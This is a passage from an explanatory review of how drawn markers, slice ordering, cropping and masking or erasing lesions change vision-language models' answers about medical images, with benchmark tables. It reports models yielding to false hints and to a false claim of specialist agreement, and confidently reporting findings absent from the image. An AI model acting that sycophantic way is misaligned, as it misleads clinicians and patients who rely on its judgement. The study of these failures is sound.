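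The label results may matter for medical images too, since the model also has to be able to read a letter beside a lesion. But the effect may not be the same size for a question about a single boxed nodule, which doesn't require the model to read labels or compare two points as these tasks do.

Someone could exploit these effects to make a model look better or worse. For example, on a set of depth questions from BLINK, an older benchmark, InternVL3-8B scored 76.5% with the default circles and came fourth. With squares, it scored 63.5% and came eighth. With larger label text, it scored 77.6% and came third, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers chose the marker and the sample of questions together to produce these rankings, so the 13-point drop is not a typical effect of changing circles to squares.

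The sample was also small, probably 85 questions, since all the scores in the example are multiples of 1/85. If so, the drop amounts to 11 answers and the rise to third place to one answer. The models' ranking also changed between random samples of 100 VPBench questions, even though the marker stayed the same. Shifts were typically smaller on the larger VPBench depth set than on BLINK, but still large enough to reorder models with similar scores.

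Rankings can change even when people can hardly see a difference between the pictures. The same researchers saved the BLINK images at different levels of JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller by discarding fine detail. The order of the models on the depth questions changed substantially, while only one pair swapped places on MME, a more general test without markers. The researchers suggest that the depth questions depend more on fine visual detail.

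This result concerns photographs, but minor changes can also affect answers about medical images. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) slightly changed the contrast and brightness of images from GMAI-MMBench, or rotated them slightly. For each kind of change, it collected more than 100 cases per model in which the answer flipped. These cases were selected, so they do not give a flip rate, but they show that a model's answer can depend on display settings that radiologists routinely adjust.

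### Reversing, shuffling and moving slices

Reordering the slices of a scan changes its framing without drawing or removing anything. Khoramfar and colleagues measured the effect with the brain scans from the first section, where the model has to tell glioblastoma from metastasis or reply UNSURE. They reversed the slices, shuffled them in three random orders, and moved all the slices with tumour or swelling to the start or the end of the sequence.

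Each patient had two kinds of MRI scan. On a T1 scan with contrast dye, the active parts of a tumour appear bright. A T2 scan shows water, so swelling stands out. The table gives the percentage of diagnoses that differed from the model's answer for the normal order, with the T1 figure first. The shuffled figures are averages over the three random orders.

| | Reversed | Shuffled | Tumour first | Tumour last |
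|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.1 / 21.1 | 8.8 / 18.5 | 8.9 / 14.4 | 4.4 / 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.6 / 14.4 | 8.5 / 12.2 | 3.3 / 12.2 | 7.8 / 7.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7.8 / 16.7 | 13.3 / 22.2 | 10.0 / 11.1 | 10.0 / 7.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | 23.9 / 48.9 | 20.1 / 52.6 | 21.6 / 45.6 | 13.6 / 26.7 |

MedGemma, the only medical model of the four, changed its diagnosis most often. Reversing the T2 slices changed almost half of its answers. It had diagnosed 43 patients correctly from the T2 scan in the normal order, and 17 of those diagnoses became wrong or UNSURE. GPT-5.4 had diagnosed 47 patients correctly, and only three of those diagnoses became wrong or UNSURE.

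Flips were more common on T2 than on T1 in almost every comparison. The models were also less accurate on T2. GPT-5.4 scored 52% on T2 and 72% on T1, while MedGemma scored 48% and 64%. This fits the earlier point that small disturbances mainly change answers when a model is uncertain. Lower accuracy also leaves more wrong answers that a flip can correct. Reversing the T2 slices changed 13 of GPT-5.4's diagnoses, and 10 of the new ones were correct. Measuring only accuracy would have made the reversed order look better without showing that the model's answers depended on slice order.

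The lower flip rates are hard to interpret because there are no repeated runs with the slices in the same order. In the repeat test by Felizzi and colleagues, 5% of answers changed between identical runs, which is close to GPT-5.4's 5.6% for reversed T1 scans. Random variation of that size could not explain MedGemma's 48.9%.

Reversing the slices also changed where models placed the tumour. The individual images were not mirrored, so a tumour in the left half of the brain stayed there. But GPT-5.4 switched between left and right for 20.5% of T2 scans, more often than it changed the diagnosis. MedGemma more often switched to answering that the side could not be determined, in 54.5% of T2 cases.

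The models' ability to find the tumour along the sequence was more stable. The team asked them to list the slices on which they saw the lesion, then measured the overlap with the neuroradiologists' annotations by dividing the number of slices on both lists by the number on at least one. For GPT-5.4 on T2, the overlap was 0.77 in the normal order and 0.79 in the reversed order, so the reported location remained about as accurate while some diagnoses changed. This differs from the chest X-ray results, where showing the location seems to have been the main benefit. However, the slices a model lists may not reflect what it based its diagnosis on.

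Word order in the instructions affected MedGemma more than any slice order did. Listing metastasis before glioblastoma changed 59% of its T1 diagnoses and 68% of its T2 diagnoses. It changed between 6% and 17% of the other three models' diagnoses, roughly the same range as for slice order.

Khoramfar and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 100 patients from BraTS, a public collection of brain tumour scans, where the models had to tell high-grade from low-grade tumours. Reversing the slice order changed 8% of GPT-5.4's diagnoses on T1 scans and 14% on T2 scans. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 14% and 26%. The sensitivity to order therefore extends beyond one hospital group and one pair of diagnoses.

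### Whether any marker is best

No marker was best in all of these experiments, and some did well in one but badly in another. The arrow gave BiomedCLIP its best score on VinDr-CXR but gave GPT-5.6 its worst on the COVID-19 X-rays. Circles did well on most chest X-rays but were second-worst for polyps. The overlay was the best of the 12 drawings for polyps, even though it tints the tissue it marks.

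For medical images, the best marker seems to depend more on the type of image than on the model. Huang and colleagues identified the best single marker for both their trained version of Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5.6. For both models, calipers were best on chest X-rays and the overlay was best on polyps. On breast ultrasound, a filled outline was best for Qwen and tied for first for GPT-5.6. On kidney CT, the inset was best for Qwen and second-best for GPT-5.6. This comparison covers only two models, and the chest X-ray experiments and VPBench both found clearer differences between models. Still, this much agreement would be surprising if the best marker simply depended on the model.

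If the best drawing depends on the image, software might learn to choose it. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to pick one of the 12 for each question. It saw the plain image, the question and the shape of the mask, but none of the finished drawings. They compared its accuracy with that of the overlay and of the best single drawing for each dataset:

| | Overlay | Best single drawing | Learned choice |
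|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 85.2 | 87.5 | 86.7 |
| Chest X-ray | 64.1 | 70.4 | 71.8 |
| Polyps | 78.0 | 78.0 | 78.5 |
| Kidney CT | 74.0 | 74.6 | 75.2 |

The learned choice beat the overlay on all four datasets, but the improvement was large only on chest X-rays. The best single drawing is harder to beat because the team picked it after seeing the test results. The learned choice came within one question of it on breast ultrasound, beat it by one question on polyps, and beat it by about 16 questions out of 1,166 on chest X-rays. For the chest X-ray questions, the learned choice was calipers 38% of the time, a crop 26%, and the overlay 17%.

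Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning which drawing suits a type of image, and adjusting the choice to each question seems to add little. Tests on unfamiliar data support this. Trained on the other three datasets and tested on the COVID-19 X-rays, the system reached 65.6% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for the overlay and 70.0% for the best single drawing, which is only a third of the possible gain. Trained on those X-rays and tested on chest X-rays from other collections, it achieved about 70% of the possible gain. A hospital that wanted to choose a marker this way would need test cases with known answers for each type of scan, and probably for each type of question too.

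## Marks that are wrong or give the answer away

A marker can be in the wrong place, especially if software drew it and no doctor checked it. An accurate marker can also reveal so much that the model can answer without judging the tissue.

### Boxes from the model itself

Researchers can ask the model for a box instead of having a doctor draw one. The model gives the coordinates of the relevant region, software crops the image to that box, and the model answers from the crop. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this procedure on VQA-RAD and SLAKE in *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* SLAKE includes boxes around organs and abnormalities, so the team could compare them with the models' own boxes for 418 requests such as "Locate the liver."

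They scored each box by its overlap with the true one:

overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one of them

A perfect box scores 1, and a box that encloses the whole organ but is four times as large as it should be scores 0.25. GPT-5.5 did best with an average of 0.24, followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 0.20 and GPT-5.1 with 0.16. Two medical models, Lingshu-7B and MedGemma-4B, scored 0.07 and 0.05. Both did worse than drawing the same box in the middle of every image, which scored 0.10.

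Small targets were the hardest. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.44 on the largest quarter of the targets and 0.06 on the smallest quarter. When asked to box a lesion, models often boxed the whole organ around it.

Some models also confused left and right. In 56 requests that named a side, such as "Left Kidney", GPT-5.1 put the centre of its box in the wrong half of the image 42 times, compared with about 28 expected by chance. GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-5.1 may often have taken "left" to mean the left of the picture, although scans usually show the patient's left side on the right.

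### Misplaced boxes and unreadable ones

A low score can also mean that software failed to read the model's reply. In an earlier run, the team's program accepted coordinates only in square brackets and lost up to half of GPT-5.1's crops. Losing crops makes the two-step procedure look more like ordinary question answering than it is. After the team fixed the program, the general models gave a readable box for 99–100% of requests, so the low scores reflect boxes in the wrong place.

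A training experiment separated the two problems more clearly. The team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in three ways, using the same medical questions and answers each time:

| Training | Readable boxes | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0 of 418 | none |
| Answers and shuffled boxes | 418 of 418 | 0.02 |
| Answers and correct boxes | 418 of 418 | 0.39 |

After training on answers alone, the model replied to requests for a box with phrases such as "Left Lung". It learned the format but not the location when trained on shuffled boxes, and learned both when trained on correct ones. In the last case, its boxes still had an overlap of 0.36 with the correct boxes on images it had not seen in training. All three versions answered SLAKE questions much better than the original model, so these differences could not be seen from their answers.

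### Why correct crops did not help

If misplaced boxes were the main problem, cropping to the true box should fix it. Chen, Shi and colleagues tested this on the 589 SLAKE questions about organs, abnormalities, positions and sizes. The table gives accuracy on closed questions, which have a yes/no or one-word answer. The first two columns cover the whole SLAKE test set, and the last two cover only the 589 questions:

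| | Full image | Crop to model's box | Full image (589) | Crop to true box (589) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 70.6 | 84.8 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.1 | 63.1 | 78.3 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.0 | 61.6 | 72.7 | 64.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.1 | 59.3 | 60.9 | 59.9 |

Cropping the image to the model's own box lowered accuracy for three of the four models. Cropping to the true box lowered it for all four, by 0.9 to 18 points. Scores on open questions, which call for a longer answer, fell for every model with either crop.

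The team concludes that cropping is the wrong way to use a box, because it discards the surrounding anatomy. This is plausible, particularly since some of the 589 questions are about position and size, which a crop can make unanswerable. But a crop also changes the scale and appearance of the image, and the team acknowledges that the experiment doesn't separate these effects. The team suggests testing crops with wider margins and crops of the same size from elsewhere in the image.

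The results don't show what a misplaced box does when the rest of the image stays visible. The chest X-ray tests by Denner and colleagues suggest that a small placement error is tolerable, but this may not hold for a box on the wrong organ.

### Whether models notice a wrong marker

A bad marker would do less harm if the model could recognise and ignore it. That requires comparing the marker with the tissue. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of this skill on CT and MRI images in *Med-R²*. They drew several boxes in different colours and asked which one contained a given lesion, such as fluid around the heart.

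Ten of the 14 models chose the correct box between 34% and 40% of the time. The published example has three boxes, and if that is typical, guessing would score 33%. GPT-5.2 scored 34.1%, although it did well on some of the benchmark's other tasks. The three Hulu-Med medical models did much better, at 62% to 69%. The task can therefore be done from the images, so unclear lesions alone cannot explain the other models' low scores.

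A second version added a false hint to the question, such as "It seems to be blue?" Accuracy fell for all 14 models, and Hulu-Med-7B's fell from 65% to 34%. The boxes were still correct, so the models followed a wrong suggestion in the text, as in the sycophancy results discussed earlier.

Ma and colleagues also had the models write reports on images with helpful or distracting boxes. All 14 models' reports shared fewer words with the reference report when the boxes were distracting. The drop was sometimes large (GPT-4o fell from 8.5 to 4.1 on a 100-point scale), but scores were low even with helpful boxes. Word overlap is also a poor measure of medical accuracy, so these results are only weak evidence of medical errors.

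A more direct test comes from Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *CheXpercept*. They showed models a chest X-ray with a mask overlay on a lesion and asked whether the mask needed "any major revision". On 700 X-rays, the mask was one that medical experts had approved as accurate. On another 700, software had deliberately deformed an approved mask by pushing parts of its edge outwards or inwards. The table shows how often some of the 14 models asked for a revision, in percent:

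| | Deformed mask | Accurate mask | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.0 | 38.9 | 57.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.4 | 56.9 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.4 | 23.0 | 54.7 |
| MedGemma 27B | 9.3 | 7.4 | 50.9 |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 83.7 | 85.1 | 49.3 |

Because the two groups are equally large, accuracy depends only on the difference between the first two columns:

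accuracy = 50% + ½ × (revisions requested for deformed masks − revisions requested for accurate masks)

GLM-4.6V approved every mask and MedGemma 1.5 4B rejected most of them, but both scored about 50%. Neither distinguished good masks from bad ones. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 14 models, approved almost half of the deformed masks.

The models seem to have trouble comparing the mask with the lesion underneath. They had less trouble finding the disease, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 90% of the time about whether a lesion was present. The strongest models could also make out the shape of a mask. In a later question, the researchers told the models which points on the edge to move and asked them to pick the corrected mask from four options. GPT-5.4 chose correctly in 69.9% of cases, compared with about 25% for guessing. A model can do this by comparing each outline with the points, without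 identifying where the lesion ends.

"Major" is open to interpretation, and some of the deformed masks may have looked acceptable. The models date from early 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Choi and colleagues did not test whether a deformed mask changes a diagnosis, and it might not if it still covers most of the lesion. But the results give little reason to expect a model to warn the user when a segmentation program makes a mistake.

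### Arrows and overlays in medical test questions

A correct marker can cause a different problem: it can act as a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer without being the medical evidence for it. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for such cues in six collections of medical multiple-choice questions (7,706 questions and 13,940 images). Some questions come from medical journals and exam-preparation material, where an editor may have added an arrow to help readers.

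An automatic screen found drawn marks or overlays on 4,970 images (36%). Many were harmless or necessary, for example because the question was about the structure at the arrow. A stricter check by GPT-5.4 left 856 questions (11%) in which an added mark pointed directly to a finding relevant to the answer and the question made sense without the mark. The marks included arrows, circles, boxes, outlines and coloured overlays.

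The 11% does not include calipers, which the strict check excluded. But Wang and colleagues list calipers as a possible shortcut, because they can reveal a lesion's size or show that it exceeds a diagnostic threshold. They recommend removing the calipers if the test is meant to make the model judge size, or else stating the size in the question. A crop centred on a lesion raises a similar concern, because it reveals where someone found something.

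To measure the effect of the marks, the team used an image editor to paint over them in 200 images and fill in the tissue beneath. Medical experts reviewed 46 of the edits and found 45 valid, with a minor concern about the other. Sixteen models then answered the questions ten times with each version. The table shows five of them:

| | Change in accuracy without the mark (points) | Answers using the mark that became wrong without it |
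|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.05 | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −3.55 | 14.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | −3.75 | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | −0.95 | 4.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | −0.05 | 1.7% |

Removing the marks lowered the 16 models' scores by about one point on average. Even Qwen3.5-35B's 3.75-point drop equals only seven or eight of the 200 questions. If the edited images are typical of the 11% of questions with strong hints, removing all such hints would lower this model's score on the six collections by about 0.4 points (0.11 × 3.75).

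The figures in the last column are uncertain. GPT-5.4 judged whether a model had used the mark by reading the model's explanation, but models can follow a mark without mentioning it, as the polygon experiment by Rahimiakbar and colleagues showed. The column also counts only answers that got worse. Some of these would have changed between two runs on the same image anyway, so the figures probably overstate the harm for answers that did mention the mark.

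The wording of the questions helped models far more than the marks did. Thirteen open models averaged 62.6% accuracy with the image and 54.0% without it. In another of the team's experiments, lengthening a wrong option so that the correct one no longer stood out as the longest lowered accuracy by 6.6 points.

Written labels are rarer than arrows but can be more revealing. In 65 cases, text inside the image named or strongly suggested the correct answer. The team judged that it could edit only 15 of these without damaging the image or redesigning the question. It recommends leaving out or rewriting the other 50.

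### Pen marks on skin

Shortcuts of this kind were also a problem for earlier medical AI. Doctors often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before removing it, and these pen marks appear in photographs. In 2019, Winkler and colleagues reported in JAMA Dermatology how such marks affected a neural network that classified moles as melanoma or benign. The network gave only a melanoma score and did not answer questions in text.

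The test compared pictures of the same 23 melanomas and 107 benign moles with and without pen marks. The network wrongly flagged 17 of the benign moles as melanoma without the marks and 58 with them. When the researchers cropped the pictures to remove the marks, it flagged 3. The network had probably learned from its training images that marked moles were more often cancerous.

In the later paper *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2022), Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei made melanoma classifiers less sensitive to pen marks and rulers by training them to discard information about both.

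If most marked moles in an ordinary test are melanomas, relying on the pen marks raises accuracy, so the shortcut can look harmless. The error becomes visible only when somebody marks benign moles too. Cropping worked much better here than in the SLAKE experiment. A cropped close-up of a mole may still contain most of the evidence, whereas a question about an organ's position depends on what surrounds the organ.

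### When a marker is help and when it is leakage

A radiologist may put an arrow on a scan before asking a colleague for an opinion, and nobody would call it cheating for the colleague to look where it points. If a model will receive marked images in practice, a test should include them. Wang and colleagues accept this argument and note that the same annotation can be useful in an assisted workflow but invalid in a test of whether a model can find the lesion unaided.

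An arrow may help a model find a small lesion, which the model then judges from the tissue. A fall in accuracy after the arrow is removed therefore doesn't show by itself that the model took an unfair shortcut. Whether such help is fair depends on what the test is meant to measure.

A marker is help if it tells the model something the user would already know and leaves the question itself open. It is leakage if it provides part of the answer that the model is supposed to work out. The same box can be either:

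| Question | Marker | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Is the nodule in the box benign or malignant? | The same kind of box on every nodule | Help |
| Is there a nodule on this scan? | A box only on scans with a nodule | Leakage |
| Is the nodule larger than 8 mm? | Calipers labelled "11 mm" | Leakage |
| Is this mole a melanoma? | Pen marks mostly on moles that doctors suspect | Leakage |
| What is the structure at the arrow? | An arrow | Part of the question |

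How the marks are distributed across the cases is as important as what they look like. Suppose half of the nodules in a test are malignant, and somebody has boxed 90% of the malignant ones but only 30% of the benign ones. A program that answered "malignant" whenever it saw a box, and "benign" otherwise, would be right 80% of the time:

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.80

If every nodule had a box, the same program would score 50%. Researchers can check for this leakage by trying to predict the answers from only the markers' presence, type, size and position. If that works better than guessing, the markers carry information about the answer. Some of that information may be legitimate, since larger nodules are more likely to be cancerous, but the model would no longer have to measure the nodule itself.

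The whole-lung masks that Huang and colleagues used for the COVID-19 X-rays avoided leakage. Only patients with COVID-19 had outlines of infected tissue, so showing the model those outlines would have given away the diagnosis. In the tests by Denner and colleagues, a large box over the heart would be fair if a doctor had drawn it to ask what was wrong there, but it would be leakage in a test of whether the model can detect an enlarged heart on its own.

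Software that draws a box only when it detects a possible lesion is a harder case, because the box is itself evidence that a lesion is present. Giving that evidence to the vision-language model can be useful. But if the model answers "yes" whenever there is a box, its agreement adds no information, and it will repeat the software's false alarms. A test for this use should include scans on which the software drew a box around healthy tissue, because a model that accepts every box would score well if all the boxes were correct.

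## Covering or erasing the finding

Researchers hide or remove the finding and ask the same question again to test whether a consistent model is using the finding.

### Why the test needs a control mask

The model answers the same question about three versions of each image: the unaltered image, one with a mask over the finding, and one with a mask of the same size elsewhere. Suppose an X-ray shows pneumonia and the model is asked whether pneumonia is present. A model that relies on the pneumonia should answer "yes" for the unaltered image, "no" or "unsure" when the mask covers the pneumonia, and "yes" when the mask covers another area.

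The control is necessary because a black rectangle does more than hide evidence. Ordinary X-rays don't contain one, so it could change the answer just by being unfamiliar. If covering the finding changes 30% of correct answers and covering another area changes 25%, only the difference can be credited to the finding:

effect of the finding = share changed by the mask on the finding − share changed by the control mask

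Here the effect is 5 percentage points. A model that changes its answer whenever it sees a patch scores zero.

### Covering findings on chest X-rays

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, used this design on 452 cases in which radiologists had drawn a box around the evidence for a finding. Software blacked out the box. For one control, it instead blacked out an equal area in the corner farthest from the finding. For the other, it blacked out the matching position on the opposite side of the chest. This second control used the exact mirror image of the box in 322 cases. In another 119, the mirror image would have overlapped the box, so the software shifted the mask. In the remaining 11, the box was too large for either position, so the mask went in a corner.

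The team tested five vision-language models, two language models that received only the question, and a classifier built on the image encoder RAD-DINO, which received only the image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that changed:

| | Finding covered | Corner covered | Matching area covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5 | 5.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8 | 3.0 | 9.6 |
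| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5 | 9.8 | 13.5 |
| RAD-DINO classifier | 6.3 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The fifth vision-language model, Mistral-Small-4, gave only 25 correct answers, too few to interpret.

The measured effect of the finding depends heavily on the choice of control. For MedGemma, it is 27.9 points with the corner mask but 18.2 with the matching mask. For Qwen, it falls from 7.7 to 4.0. In all four systems that changed any answers, covering the finding still had a larger effect than either control, and the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

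The matching control can also overcorrect. Pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) often affects both sides, so a mask on the opposite lung may hide real evidence. For oedema, that mask changed 33% to 58% of correct answers across the three vision-language models.

Neither control can detect a patch that makes a model more likely to report disease. The team masked only X-rays that showed the finding (452 cases), so the correct answer was always "yes". If a black patch pushed a model towards "yes", the model would keep its answer under every mask and appear not to use the finding. Masking X-rays without the finding would reveal this effect.

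Qwen kept 97% of its correct answers about enlarged hearts when the mask covered the heart. The mask's shape may have revealed the answer, since a mask drawn to fit an enlarged heart is itself wide. But Gemma changed 48% of its answers under the same masks, so the shape was not enough to keep every model's answers the same.

A model can score well on these cases without seeing the image. A text-only version of MedGemma scored 91.8%, 4.5 points more than Gemma-4-26B, which received the image. The text-only model said "yes" to nearly every question about whether a finding was present, and "yes" was always correct in these cases. On 1,976 questions that required the image and included both "yes" and "no" as correct answers, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on "yes" and "no" cases) was only 53.0%, compared with 63.4% for Gemma-4-26B.

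Lotfinia and colleagues also ran a test without patches, replacing the X-ray with another patient's. The four systems changed 48% to 60% of the answers they had originally got right when the new X-ray had the opposite correct answer, and 18% to 26% when it had the same one. This suggests they were using the image, but about half of their originally correct answers stayed the same when they should have reversed. A swap changes the whole picture, including tubes and the patient's position, so it cannot show which part of the image mattered.

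### What radiologists could still see

Most correct answers stayed the same when a mask covered the finding, which is a fault only if the rest of the X-ray no longer supported them. To check, two radiologists read 100 of the X-rays with and without masks. They were told to give their best judgement from the rest of the image if a rectangle hid the important part.

When the mask covered the finding, one radiologist changed 38.4% of the correct answers and the other changed 13.3%. The three vision-language models that used the image changed 20.5% to 27.7% on the same X-rays. Keeping an answer when the finding is covered can therefore be reasonable, so a low rate of change doesn't prove that a model ignored the evidence.

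The boxes were part of the problem. In 176 of the 452 cases, the radiologists who prepared the collection had drawn more than one box for the same finding, and the mask covered only one of them. One of the two readers rated just 50 of the 100 boxes as covering the finding's main location. In those 50 cases, that reader changed 62.2% of the correct answers, the other reader changed 24.4%, and the models changed 18.9% to 35.9%.

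The radiologists were more accurate than the models, although both changed their answers at similar rates. On 200 unmasked X-rays, half with the finding in question and half without, the radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the models scored between 50% and 73%. The radiologists had an advantage because they saw the images at more than twice the width and height.

### Erasing the lesion

Inpainting fills the lesion's area with pixels that resemble the surrounding tissue, so it leaves no black patch. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* applies this method to 219 images with lesions, including colonoscopy frames, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and brain MRI. As a control, the same program filled an area of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion intact.

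Nine commercial models answered questions such as "Is there a polyp in this image?" They could also decline to decide and refer the case, or ask for a better image. The researchers counted a lesion as denied if the model called it absent or referred the case, and measured

evidence sensitivity gap = share denied after erasure − share denied after the control edit

A perfect model would score 1. The table gives results for six of the nine models, with all columns except the last in percent:

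| | Lesion images correct | Lesion reported after erasure | Lesion reported on lesion-free images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4 | 41.1 | 9.0 | 0.470 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.0 | 48.4 | 16.7 | 0.402 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.9 | 51.6 | 25.7 | 0.342 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3 | 53.9 | 23.6 | 0.329 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6 | 58.9 | 27.8 | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8 | 61.6 | 27.8 | 0.269 |

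The models had similar accuracy on lesion images, but the rates at which they still reported a lesion after it had been erased differed by about 20 points. The control edit, made elsewhere in the image, had little effect. The published figures imply that no model reported the intact lesion as absent in more than about 14% of cases after this edit.

Some of the reports after erasure reflect a general tendency to answer "yes", since the models also reported findings on unedited images without lesions. In colonoscopy, the models answered "yes" for 27% of erased polyps when the question named a polyp, and for 52% when it asked about any abnormality. A "yes" to the general question could be correct if the image showed another abnormality.

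When the researchers replaced the image with a plain grey one in 183 of the cases, none of the nine models reported a finding, and each asked for a better image. A test that only removed the whole image would have missed the problem, because a model can recognise that it has no scan and still report a lesion that is missing from a normal-looking scan.

Some models fail even the easier test. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) cut images into small squares and shuffled them. The most accurate of their four models kept its original answer on about 70% of the questions. The questions were closed, so some of that agreement would occur by chance.

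### Whether the lesions were really gone

Erasing a lesion can leave part of it behind, or signs of it elsewhere in the image. For example, a brain tumour may push surrounding tissue aside, and a breast mass may cast a shadow on ultrasound. The researchers therefore asked a radiologist and a gastroenterologist to read a sample of images without knowing which had been edited.

The specialists accepted 20 of 36 erasures as free of the finding and still saw it in the other 16. They also reported a finding on 5 of 36 unedited lesion-free images, so some of those 16 positive readings may be ordinary reading errors. The erasures failed the study's criterion, which allowed no positive readings.

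The nine models still reported the finding 43.3% of the time (95% interval 31.7% to 56.1%) on the 20 erasures that the specialists accepted, and 64.6% of the time on the 16 they rejected. Leftover evidence of the finding therefore explains part of the result, but probably not all of it. These figures are interim and rely on one specialist per type of image, and the gastroenterologist co-wrote the study.

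The method also works only for lesions with a clear outline. The researchers excluded 623 diffuse chest X-ray findings because filling in one area would not remove them.

### Image pairs without any editing

The best check on erasure is a pair of real images from the same patient, one with the lesion and one without, which colonoscopy videos can provide. The researchers collected 103 pairs of frames from 46 videos, with each polyp-free frame at least 10 seconds away from any frame with a marked polyp.

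They ran three of the commercial models on these pairs and calculated the gap as before, using the polyp-free frame in place of the erased image. Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.466, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.447 and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.320. The models ranked in the same order as in the erasure test, and did so again on 116 pairs from another hospital. These results give some support to the erasure test, though they cover only three models and one type of image.

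The researchers trained a fourth model, the small MedScope-4B, on erased and control-edited images. It then reported only 9.6% of erased lesions and had a gap of 0.758. Its gap on the unedited pairs stayed at 0.243, so success on erased images may not carry over to real ones.

Traces of editing do not seem to have been the model's main cue, though it may have learned to recognise them. A program trained to find such traces could often tell control-edited images from unedited ones (AUROC 0.826). But when the researchers pasted the original lesion back into the erased image, which left the edited edge around it, an early version of the model denied only 7% of lesions, compared with 87% after full erasure and 20% after half the lesion was erased.

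### Answering from a covered region

In *MedVIGIL*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models an explicit option to say that the evidence was missing. Three radiologists prepared 300 cases, each with five answer options, one of them a safe response such as "insufficient visual evidence". A fourth radiologist, from another institution, answered the same questions for comparison.

The main measure is the silent-failure rate, the share of false-premise questions to which a model gives something other than the safe response. For example, a model is asked how large the collapse on the left is when the X-ray shows collapse at the top of the right lung. The rate ranged from 22% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 63% for Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 6% for the radiologist. These images were unaltered, so the rate measures how often a model accepts a false statement in the question, much like the sycophancy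 results.

In the test closer to a covering mask, a grey patch covered the region of interest, so the safe response was correct. The radiologist chose it 86.5% of the time. GPT-5.5 did best of the 16 models at 49.0%, followed by GPT-5.4-mini at 42.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 41.7%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose it 13.5% of the time, although it answered 73% of the original questions correctly.

The radiologist's high score suggests that the patch usually removed the necessary evidence. The chest X-ray readers may have kept more of their answers partly because they had to say "yes" or "no". The result is easier to interpret when "insufficient evidence" is an allowed answer.

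A model can also score high on the covered images by being too cautious. GPT-5.4-nano chose the safe response for 39% of them, but it was right on only 32% of the original questions and 12% of those where only the region of interest was visible. The published scores don't show how often a model answered the original correctly and then withdrew that answer.

The benchmark's overall grounding score hides this behaviour completely. Let R be accuracy when only the region is visible, and M accuracy when the region is covered. For all 16 models, the formula reduces to

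grounding = ½ × [(R − M + 50) + M] = ½ × (R + 50)

M cancels out, so the models lost no points for answering from a covered region. The separate scores on covered images are therefore more informative.

Jiang and colleagues also covered the region with patches of three increasing sizes in 80 cases. GPT-5.5 gave the safe response in 2.5% of cases with the full image, then in 8.8%, 25.0% and 58.8% as the patch grew. With the largest patch, it changed its answer in 70% of cases, so in at least 11% it switched to a different definite answer. The increase in safe responses fits a loss of evidence but does not prove that this was the cause, because larger patches are also more conspicuous and the study did not test patches of the same size elsewhere in the image.

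### Firm answers without an image

Consistency would be more reassuring if answers based on the image were firmer than answers based on something else. In *Conviction Without Evidence*, Felizzi and colleagues tested for this difference using 60 questions from the Italian medical licensing exam. Each question had a written case description and an image, which the researchers replaced with a white rectangle in half the runs.

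For 38 of the 60 questions, the model had given the same correct answer in all ten earlier runs with the image and all ten without it, so the text alone was enough to produce that answer. This should be less common for short questions about a scan, whose text contains fewer clues.

The researchers then challenged the answers. Simply asking for reconsideration changed 62.5% of answers given with the image and 51.8% of those given without it. Falsely claiming that three specialists agreed on another option changed 94.4% and 98.1%, respectively. Answers given without the image were not clearly easier to overturn, but the sample was small, and the false claim changed nearly all the answers in both groups, which left little room for a difference.

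There were only four questions that the model answered correctly with the image but not without it. It dropped all four correct answers when first challenged. The model's comments about missing images were not a reliable safeguard, since 29 of the 35 responses that mentioned a missing image still gave a confident answer.

This experiment tested stability in a conversation, and a model might respond differently to a redrawn marker. But the chest X-ray results also suggest that firmness is a poor sign that a model is using the image. Qwen's average confidence was 82% for correct answers that changed when the mask covered the finding, and 94% for those that stayed the same. The other systems showed the same pattern. This is partly expected, since uncertain answers change more easily.

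### Combining the two tests

If researchers redraw the marker and cover the finding on the same cases, they may see patterns like these:

| Marker redrawn | Finding covered | Other area covered | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps answer | Keeps answer | Keeps answer | The answer doesn't need the covered area |
| Keeps answer | Withdraws answer | Keeps answer | The answer depends on the covered area |
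| Keeps answer | Withdraws answer | Withdraws answer | The model may be reacting to the patch |
| Changes answer | Withdraws answer | Keeps answer | The model uses the area, but the marker affects its judgement |

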